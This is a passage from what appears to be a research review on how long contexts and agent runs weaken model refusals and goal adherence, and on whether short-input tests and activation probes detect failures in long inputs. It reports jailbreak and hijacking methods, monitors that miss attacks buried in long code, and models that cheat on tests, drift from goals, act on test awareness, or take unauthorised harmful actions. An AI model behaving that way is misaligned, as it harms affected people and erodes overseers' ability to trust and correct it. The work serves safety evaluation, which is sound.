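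The short prompts may succeed. When Lu and colleagues strongly steered models away from the Assistant end of their axis, the models often wrote in a mystical style, and short role instructions also move models away from that end. But similar prose could come from different internal states, and a model asked to play a mystic might return to normal at the next question more readily than one that had taken 30 turns to reach that style.

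## What do long reasoning and long agent runs do to the model that produces them?

A model that reasons at length or works as an agent also fills its context with its own output. Unlike a model talking to a copy of itself, it has a goal, and an agent regularly reads new material such as error messages and test results. As the run continues, the context gets longer, its content changes, and the model's own output usually makes up a larger share of it.

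To separate these influences, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed. For example, an agent that makes many mistakes early in a run may make more later because it reads its own mistakes, or because the task is hard. The experimenter can rule out the second explanation by inserting mistakes into the record of an easy task. Identical tokens produce the same activations whoever wrote them, so any change in later behaviour must come from the text.

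### Refusal signals during reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked how strongly models' activations pointed to a refusal, from the start of a harmful request to the end of the reasoning. They trained a classifier that turns an activation *h* into a probability of refusal,

*P* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where training sets *w* and *b*, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If *w* · *h* + *b* is 2, for example, *P* is 0.88, and if it is −2, *P* is 0.12.

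In models with weak safety training, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that marks the end of the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

The refusal signal in these models therefore dropped at the closing tokens rather than fading gradually as the reasoning grew. Because the closing tokens are always the same, the drop must depend on earlier text, which attention carries forward. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small group of attention heads. Disabling 3 percent of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop and led to more refusals, but this changed both the length and the content of the reasoning.

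The classifier learned refusal from answers to harmful requests and compliance from ordinary chats, so it may partly detect harmful topics. This makes the high scores during the reasoning weak evidence that a model was about to refuse. The drop at the end is more convincing, because disabling the attention heads responsible for it changed the models' answers.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found a more gradual decline in the projection of Qwen3-14B's activations onto a refusal direction when the reasoning was about something other than the request. This direction strongly affects behaviour. Adding it to the activations reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered from 94 percent to 1 percent.

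The paper compares six lengths of reasoning about a harmless problem, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the projection for harmful requests fell, most clearly in the late layers, while the projection for harmless requests hardly changed. The paper also shows that attackers can exploit this decline.

The requests and the subject of the reasoning stayed the same, so the added text must have caused the decline. But all of that text was harmless, so the experiment can't show whether the cause was length or dilution. Equally long reasoning about the harmful request might have kept the projection high. Harmless requests also have low projections onto this direction, so the decline isn't evidence that the model reached a region that short prompts cannot reach.

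### Models that reason themselves out of refusing

Reasoning about the request itself can also weaken a refusal. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open-weight models given extra training in reasoning about mathematics, science or code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent of 313 harmful requests before this training and 60 to 95 percent afterwards.

In 20 to 60 percent of the successful cases, the reasoning contained a sentence that justified helping. For example, a model assumed that someone asking how to steal credit card data was a security professional, although nothing in the request suggested it. In more than 85 percent of the cases with such a sentence, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal.

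Yong and Bach then measured activations in one of these models, s1.1-7B, along two directions, one for compliance and one for how harmful the model represents a request to be. Whenever a self-persuading sentence appeared, they had the model rewrite it until another model no longer judged it self-persuading. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacements lowered the compliance score by 0.2 and raised the harmfulness score by 0.1.

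The request, the earlier reasoning and the author were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that one sentence can shift the model's internal state. Length had little effect, since the models reasoned for only 500 tokens.

It is less clear how much these sentences contribute to the harmful answers. In s1.1-7B, the compliance score was already high at the end of the request, before the model had written anything, so the reasoning might justify a decision that the extra training had largely settled. However, the model refused more often when, immediately after a self-persuading sentence, it was steered towards representing the request as harmful. Yong and Bach also cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that preventing reasoning models from thinking made them substantially safer.

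Yong and Bach reduced the problem in this model by adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to its training data. The resulting model refused more than 95 percent of requests on safety tests, although about 37 percent of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained self-persuasion. Self-persuasion can therefore lead to a harmful answer in one model but not in another.

### Reasoning can also hold a refusal in place

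In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning protects its refusals against steering. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused, steered the model away from refusing, and varied the reasoning in its context.

| Steering during the answer | Reasoning in the context | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | The model's original reasoning | 0% |
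| Yes | The model's original reasoning | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | New reasoning written under steering | 94% |
| No | New reasoning written under steering | 48% |

Steering worked much better without the original reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning helped maintain the refusal. But removing the reasoning might have made the model more compliant even without steering, and the comparison lacks a condition with neither steering nor reasoning to test this.

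In the last condition, the experimenters switched steering off, so only the text could carry its effect. With that text, the model still produced about half as many answers as it did with steering and new reasoning together. Mishra and colleagues proved that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state, but here ordinary tokens reproduced much of the steered behaviour.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, reached a similar conclusion from behaviour alone. For each of 1,946 prompts, they had each of four models write five chains of reasoning and then five answers from each chain. The answers varied much less when they held the reasoning fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determined the outcome.

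One experiment tested where in the reasoning the outcome is decided. It used 32 prompts per model, selected because different reasoning led to different outcomes, and regenerated the rest of the reasoning from successive points. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome became clear gradually, while in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B the opening sentence often decided it.

For one request about identity theft, the researchers inserted different opening sentences and generated 15 continuations of each. The average compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0 when the sentence described the question as something another person was asking and 0.98 when it presented the question as something the model was trying to work out. In a second model trained on reasoning from the same source, the same two sentences gave scores of 0.13 and 1.00.

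The two sentences were about equally long, and the second model had written neither. The difference therefore came from their content. The model was already undecided on these prompts, so an opening sentence probably has less influence on most requests.

### Flipping between two answers

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a different kind of conflict, which it calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers. In one geometry problem, it repeatedly calculated the correct area, 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and eventually gave 48 as its final answer.

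Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems where the training answer key was wrong. Training had rewarded the model for answering 48, but its reasoning led to 24. Anthropic did not see similar distress in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to arise often outside training.

The company also examined the model's features, which are activation patterns extracted by a program and labelled by researchers. It traced the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Another tool converts activations into written descriptions. One description, generated from activations on the problem's text, referred to 48 as the standard answer.

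The model therefore already tended to answer 48 before the reasoning began, and a short prompt was enough to trigger that tendency. The long reasoning produced the repeated switching, because the model kept recalculating the correct answer. Each written "48" may also have made the next one more likely. A researcher could test this by replacing the earlier 48s in the transcript and letting the model continue.

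Anthropic found a feature related to panic and anxiety in these episodes, and estimated that it was active in about 0.5 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. It was also active in many other long chains of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. Since Anthropic did not compare reasoning of different lengths on the same problem, the feature could reflect length or difficulty.

### Internal signals during repeated failure

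In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic tracked similar signals while a task kept failing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then used the model's activations on these stories to compute a direction for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". They stress that these directions do not show that the model feels anything.

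In one run, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. The projection onto the "desperate" direction started low and rose as attempts failed. It was also high when Claude noticed that the test lists followed a regular pattern and considered a shortcut that would give wrong sums for other lists. It fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

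In this single transcript, the length, the number of failures and the model's plans all changed together, so the rise could reflect the latest error message, the growing record of failures, or the model moving closer to a decision to cheat. A run of the same length in which the tests passed would help separate these explanations.

The steering experiments are stronger evidence that the direction affects behaviour. On seven impossible programming tasks, Claude cheated about 5 percent of the time when the researchers steered it away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when they steered it towards it. "Calm" had the opposite effect, with Claude cheating about 65 percent of the time when steered away from it and 10 percent when steered towards it. Some of the answers Claude gave when steered towards "desperate" contained no sign of emotion, so a monitor that only reads text could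 miss the change.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that these signals track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, so a story about a sad character can shift them temporarily. The signals do not simply accumulate inside the model. Any lasting effect has to come through the context, as the model attends to earlier tokens.

That context can include information about length. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a long coding session in which the "desperate" direction became active when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. A short prompt stating that few tokens remained might have the same effect.

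### Rejection with the number of turns held fixed

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that the single transcript lacks. They gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections of its answers or seven neutral replies, then a chance to break a rule. Depending on the scenario, the model could read a forbidden answer key, claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, agree with a false statement or quit.

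Across 72 scenarios, the model misbehaved 49 percent of the time after neutral replies and 65 percent after rejections. Almost all of the increase came from reading the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. Both conversations had the same number of turns, so length in turns cannot explain the difference. However, the model wrote its own side of both, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the rejections from the effect of the apologies and failed attempts that followed them.

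The researchers also trained classifiers to detect frustration and desperation in the model's activations. After rejections, the frustration score rose by 1.2 standard deviations and the desperation score by 1.4. A one-standard-deviation increase in either score went with a 0.27 increase in the log-odds of misbehaviour, even after adjusting for the number of rejections. A separate model's rating of how frustrated the text sounded did not predict misbehaviour.

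A rough calculation, multiplying 0.27 by 1.2, gives an increase of about 0.32 in the log-odds, which would raise misbehaviour from 49 percent to about 57 percent. If frustration caused the misbehaviour, the frustration score could therefore account for about half of the observed increase.

The steering results do not support that assumption. Steering Gemma towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, about as much as steering in a random direction did. This seems to contradict the results for Claude, but Jhaveri and colleagues used only weak steering and a different model. They consider their result weak evidence against a causal role.

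When a single neutral turn followed the rejection, the frustration in the model's replies fell almost to zero, but its scores on a questionnaire about negative feelings remained elevated. Rejection did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

In another test, the researchers kept the whole conversation fixed and changed the model. They fine-tuned Gemma on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, rewritten with calm or neutral commentary. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same histories of seven rejections, all written with the original model. Fine-tuning on the solutions with neutral commentary reduced misbehaviour from 65 to 48 percent.

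Training can therefore change how a model responds to the same history. But the fine-tuned model also misbehaved less after neutral replies, so most of the improvement was not specific to rejection. The original model, not the fine-tuned one, wrote its side of the histories, which may have affected the comparison slightly.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured only behaviour, but they separated length from content more cleanly. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

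If every step had the same probability *p* of success and one mistake ruined the task, the chance of completing *t* steps would be *p*ᵗ. The number of steps at which this chance falls to one-half would be

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.99, its chance of having made no mistake falls to about 50 percent after 69 steps. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy, this would happen only if the model got about 95.5 percent of steps right, so its accuracy must have fallen during the task.

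The researchers scored each update separately, so this decline in accuracy was not just the same mistake carried forward. If a model wrongly reported a total of 40 instead of 45 and then had to add 7, they counted 47 as a correct update.

To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones it had not written, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every condition had the same number of turns and the same format.

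When the history was completely correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so this part of the decline came from the longer context. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect. But accuracy fell in both small and large models as the share of inserted errors rose, so errors in the history were enough to cause more mistakes, even though the models had not made the inserted errors themselves.

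Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it resembles in-context learning. A model that predicts likely continuations may continue a long list of wrong answers with more wrong answers, much as it follows the harmful examples in a many-shot prompt. The researchers also found the effect in more realistic agent tests, including online shopping tasks.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning made the models focus on solving the task instead of continuing the pattern. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which supports this explanation.

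Another possible reason is that these models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns and worked out each turn from scratch. If so, the protection may be weaker in newer systems that keep earlier reasoning in the context by default. Researchers could test this by inserting wrong answers into the context along with the faulty reasoning that led to them.

### Repeating an action that has just failed

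An agent usually reads its failed command and the error message before it tries again. The error should make the agent less likely to repeat the command, but the command is also in the context, where the model can copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured which influence is stronger in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

For a failed action *a*, Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

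*G* = ln *P*(*a* before the failure) − ln *P*(*a* after the failure).

The gain is positive if the record of the failure made the model less likely to repeat the action. It was negative in every model, both for simulated tool calls and for repairing short programs. On average, the natural log of the probability rose by about 1.03 per token, making each token of the failed action about 2.8 times as likely. Over ten tokens, the whole action would become about 30,000 times as likely, though its probability could still be low.

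Among four possible actions, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6 percent to 54 percent. Under greedy decoding, the models reproduced the failed action exactly in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the action had worked. This separates the total change into two parts:

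−*G* = (effect of the action's text) + (effect of learning that it failed).

The text of the action accounted for 83 percent of the harm. Information that the action had failed made repetition slightly less likely in program repair but slightly more likely in tool use.

Gumaan made the failed actions by altering correct ones, so every model read the same text and had written none of it. The earlier context was also identical in each comparison. The result is good evidence that these models copy failed actions because those actions are in the context. It is much weaker evidence about today's leading agents, because they are far larger and the copying effect weakened as model size increased.

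Telling the models not to repeat the action did not help, probably because its text was still in the context for them to copy. Replacing the exact command with a description of the failure removed 76 percent of the effect.

Deleting the failed attempt entirely was the worst option in free runs, where it multiplied exact repetitions by 2.6. Deletion restored the context in which the model had first chosen the action, so the model tended to choose it again. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing earlier history reduced self-conditioning. The results probably differ because Sinha's models faced a new word in each turn, while Gumaan's had to retry the same step.

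Retrying can still be useful. Gumaan cites Wang and colleagues (2023), who found that feedback from tools and users helped models on average. When Claude was given the impossible summation task without steering, it took the shortcut in only 30 percent of attempts. In one of the other attempts, it tried several alternatives after the failed test, then concluded that the time limit was probably too strict and kept the correct function.

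### Goal drift in long agent runs

An agent can carry out every step competently and still move away from the goal it was given. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving agents competing goals, or by first having them pursue another goal as a means to an end. They compared the agents' choices with a neutral baseline and did not measure activations.

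All the agents drifted more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and put them under pressure to change course. The amount of drift varied widely between agents of different capability. Further experiments gave evidence that agents become more susceptible to pattern-matching deeper into the context.

Pattern-matching could explain why pursuing a temporary goal has a lasting effect. Suppose an agent has to raise money before it can invest in clean energy. After 200 decisions that put profit first, its context contains one instruction about clean energy and 200 examples of seeking profit. The agent might then keep seeking profit for the same reason that a model continues a long list of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

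*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine, as showing that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. A run that long far exceeds a million-token context window, so the agent must work from only part of its history at any time. If it loses an important instruction, it could fail in a way that looks like drift.

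Researchers could distinguish between these causes by giving an agent the same instruction and then inserting one of two equally long histories, one filled with actions towards the temporary goal and the other with unrelated work. If only the first history caused drift, removing or summarising old actions would probably protect the agent better than simply shortening its context.

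## Can tests and monitors built on short inputs be trusted on long ones?

An agent that starts to lose track of its goal after 200 decisions will pass a test that stops after 20. Short inputs cost much less to write and run, so developers rely on them both to test models before release and to build monitors for models in use. How well the results apply to long inputs depends on how many different situations a test set can cover and on what a longer context changes.

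### What a clean test result rules out

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* randomly sampled conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a random sample of a million conversations contains no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. That could still mean hundreds of failures a day on a large service. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) similarly notes that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.

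The limit also applies only to the mix of conversations that the tester sampled. If one conversation in 1,000 is very long, a million random conversations include about 1,000 long ones. If the tester sees no failures in those, the tester can rule out only failure rates above 0.3 percent for long conversations. Handwritten tests may include no long conversations, because few testers would write out a whole agent run.

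Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the riskier kinds of conversation more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. A tester could draw 100,000 long conversations, which would lower the limit for that group to 0.003 percent. The tester would then weight the group at its true share, one in 1,000, in the overall estimate.

### Are there fewer regions than contexts?

Testers don't need to try every context if many contexts lead to the same region of internal states and the same behaviour. If refusals depended on a single projection, a few dozen prompts spread across its range might be enough. In Lu and colleagues' role experiments, 4 to 19 directions captured most of the variation.

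But even a few directions can produce many combinations. Dividing each direction into ten intervals gives 10,000 combinations for 4 directions and 10¹⁹ for 19. A modest test set is therefore enough only if one or two directions control the behaviour, or if the behaviour changes smoothly enough that tests can be far apart.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, studied how a model's resistance to jailbreaks changes with context unrelated to safety. By "operational state" they mean the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They fitted each attack to a model in its default state, then reused it unchanged after a system prompt had given the model one of five personalities, such as conscientious or neurotic. They tested three kinds of attack on seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 50 harmful requests.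 The table gives the success rates for LAA, an attack that uses the model's next-token probabilities.

| Model | Default state | Range across five personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10% to 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6% to 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 72% to 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38% to 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% to 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 92% to 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% to 98% |

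Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B looked equally vulnerable in the default state, but the personalities changed the attack success rate much more on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised the success rate from 2 to 58 percent under one attack, but it added only 4 percentage points under a second and did not raise it under the third. Testers therefore can't use a single worst-case personality for every attack. Without an attack, the models refused every request in every state.

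At least one of the five personalities raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce about 17.5. If the default state and the five personalities were all equally vulnerable, at least one personality would beat the default in about five out of six combinations. The large gaps are much more convincing, since 2 and 58 percent correspond to 1 and 29 successes out of 50.

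Park and colleagues then looked for a direction that explained the differences, using Llama-2-13B and the LAA attack. They recorded the activation at the last input token for each of the 50 requests in each of the six states, and trained a classifier to separate successful attacks from failed ones. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random success higher than a random failure, was 0.971 to 0.976 depending on the layer. Guessing would give 0.5. Across the six states, the average projection onto the direction correlated at 0.94 with the attack's success rate.

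The correlation is weaker evidence than a test on new prompts would be, because the researchers chose the direction for separating successes from failures in these same six states. States with more successes were therefore likely to have higher average projections. A fairer test used 15 role prompts that people had shared online, such as "Math Teacher". The same direction had an AUROC of 0.890 and a correlation of 0.61 on these prompts, so it still predicted which attacks would succeed, but less reliably. The researchers did not test whether it causes the outcome.

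Rewording the personality prompts somewhat supports the idea that there are few regions. Across ten paraphrases of each prompt, personality accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in success rates, and the order of the five personalities stayed the same. But the wording still mattered, since the original "agreeable" prompt lowered the success rate from 14 to 6 percent, while its paraphrases raised it to 18 percent on average.

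Park and colleagues include long conversation histories in their definition of an operational state but did not test them. If long histories mostly move a model along the same direction as short system prompts, testers could measure projections onto that direction in real conversations, then choose short prompts that cover the same range. Activation capping would make this easier by keeping the model out of the extreme part of the range. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation could reverse the effect of steering along a direction, so two contexts with the same projection may still need separate tests.

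### Monitors that miss attacks in long inputs

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. It adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on prompts that hid a harmful request among whole code repositories. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For comparison, they also asked language models to classify the text.

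| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
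| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose that each of a request's 50 tokens scores 4, that every other token scores −1, and that the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. With 100 other tokens, the average is (200 − 100)/150, or about 0.67, so the probe raises an alarm. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is about −1, so it doesn't.

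An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but a million tokens of code can still outweigh a short request. The sliding-window probe instead computes a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. In the invented example, the highest average would be 4 at either length.

In this case, the failure came from how the probe combined its scores, not from the long inputs taking the model's activations into an unfamiliar region. In some of the prompts, the request came before the code, so the code could not affect the request's activations. The sliding-window probe caught 97 percent of the long attacks without training on long inputs, which suggests that requests placed after the code also produced activations that a probe trained on short examples could recognise.

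Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, because the probe has more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, an input with 1,000 such windows would set it off 0.1 percent of the time, and an input with a million would set it off 63 percent of the time. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring token for each of its 20 attention heads caught every long attack but also raised false alarms on 82 percent of long harmless inputs.

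Kramár and colleagues report that training on long inputs worked slightly better than the sliding window but cost 22 times as much. They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked only the uncertain cases. With 8 percent of inputs sent to Gemini, the combination had a lower overall error than either alone.

Conversations that start out harmless and gradually become malicious were still hard to detect. The sliding-window probe missed 26 percent of these attacks, and the attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29 percent, even though the training data for both included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 percent. These attacks may be hard to detect because the harmful meaning depends on how several turns fit together, which a ten-token window captures only if the model has already combined those turns in its activations.

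Monitoring agents is a different problem because the danger may come from what the model writes rather than what a user asks, and Kramár and colleagues examined only inputs. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company also uses activation probes as the first layer of monitoring for its internal agents, followed by a reviewing model and an investigative agent. It tests the system on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. Recorded incidents are especially useful because they contain long contexts, written by the model itself, that a tester would struggle to invent.

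Monitors that read an agent's actions and reasoning may also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tracks the properties that make agents easy to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers expected.

### Can a curve fill the gap?

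In the probe experiments, accuracy on short inputs barely predicted accuracy on long ones. The six monitors in the table missed between 9 and 14 percent of short attacks, but between 1 and 99 percent of long ones. Measuring accuracy at several lengths and fitting a curve should give better predictions, if the same process operates at every length.

Predictions about long inputs depend heavily on the scale used to extrapolate from short ones. In the earlier invented example of the Bayesian switch point, the probability of adopting a character was 0.2 percent with no examples and 3 percent with 16. A straight line through these probabilities predicts about 25 percent at 128 examples, while the formula gives 96 percent. The formula works better because the evidence adds up in log-odds, but nobody could know that from the two short measurements alone.

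A curve with the right shape can also fail if the trend changes at greater lengths. For instance, the many-shot power law could not have predicted that attacks on Llama-3.1-8B would become less successful beyond 64 examples. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, attack success fell after about 1,000 tokens but rose again near the maximum context length, where a curve fitted to the decline would have predicted safety.

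Training can also create such breaks. If a developer trains a model to resist attacks only up to a certain length, the curve may look reassuringly flat in tests within that range.

A tester can check a curve by fitting it to results at shorter lengths, then comparing its predictions with results at longer lengths that are still practical to test. If a curve fitted on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens predicts poorly at 64,000, the tester has little reason to trust it at a million. Accurate predictions at 64,000 would be encouraging, but they would not rule out a change at longer lengths.

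Williams and colleagues tried a different kind of extrapolation, from difficult test prompts to rates in real use. For each type of prohibited content, they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales to results from earlier GPT-5 models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. In six of nine categories, these predictions were less accurate than estimates from replaying real conversations. They fitted each line to at most three earlier models, so they had little data to correct it.

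### How developers and institutes test longer interactions

Anthropic's system cards now report separate results for single requests and for conversations with several turns, and the two can differ. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

Anthropic also uses one model to investigate another. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, each tested model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator can play the user, invent tool results, prefill the tested model's turns and rewind the conversation. Prefilling and rewinding let it explore contexts that ordinary messages would rarely produce. But even if the scenarios perfectly represented real use, finding no cases of a particular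 failure in 2,300 sessions would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure occurs in less than about 0.13 percent of sessions.

Anthropic's automated assessment of Claude Mythos 5 did not predict how the model would behave in longer agent runs. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it reported that the assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The following month, AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had enabled internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

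In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often carried out an attack even when, asked directly about the same situation, it said that attacking would harm real people. During the runs, it frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Asking a model a short question about what would be harmful is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does during a task. Comparing the model's answers with its actions doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the agent also had a goal and tools.

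### When a model recognises the test

Each added turn in a long synthetic test also gives the model another chance to notice something artificial. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic examined the model's internal states. A judge found that in 43 percent of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantial choice. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

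A synthetic test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in long agent safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

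Models can still suspect that they are being tested after being told that they are talking to real users. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told by a system prompt that they were deployed still gave a probability of 15 to 55 percent that they were in a test. To make tests more realistic, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the simulator write several versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticised their realism, and the simulator continued with the most convincing one. They also placed coding tests inside the kind of software that real agents run in. AISI judges the realism of its tests by comparing them with recordings of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

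### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations with an older model instead of writing scenarios. They cut each conversation after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Other models checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

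Replays looked much more like real use than synthetic tests did. A classifier based on GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of each traditional test set. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, replays predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 overall, replays were no more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

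In a replay, the new model continues a conversation that another model partly wrote. This seems to have mattered little. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4 itself, the rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service.

But each replay covers only the next reply, so it can't show how a new model gradually changes its own context. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a deviation was 1 percent in a clean conversation and 45 percent after four deviations. If the older model never deviated, every replay would start from a clean conversation and measure 1 percent. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, which suggests that deviations building on earlier ones were not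 a major source of error in ordinary chats. They excluded conversations with file attachments and sessions with the coding agent Codex from this part of the study, so the finding may not hold for the longest contexts.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because their commands depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools in replays of about 120,000 internal Codex sessions. When the simulator had little information, a judge model comparing the simulated and real sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rate rose to 49.5 percent when the simulator had the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access, close to the 50 percent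 expected if the judge were guessing.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but replaying chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, gave useful estimates. Those estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. WildChat contains chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it includes no million-token agent runs, the case where outside testers most need realistic starting points.
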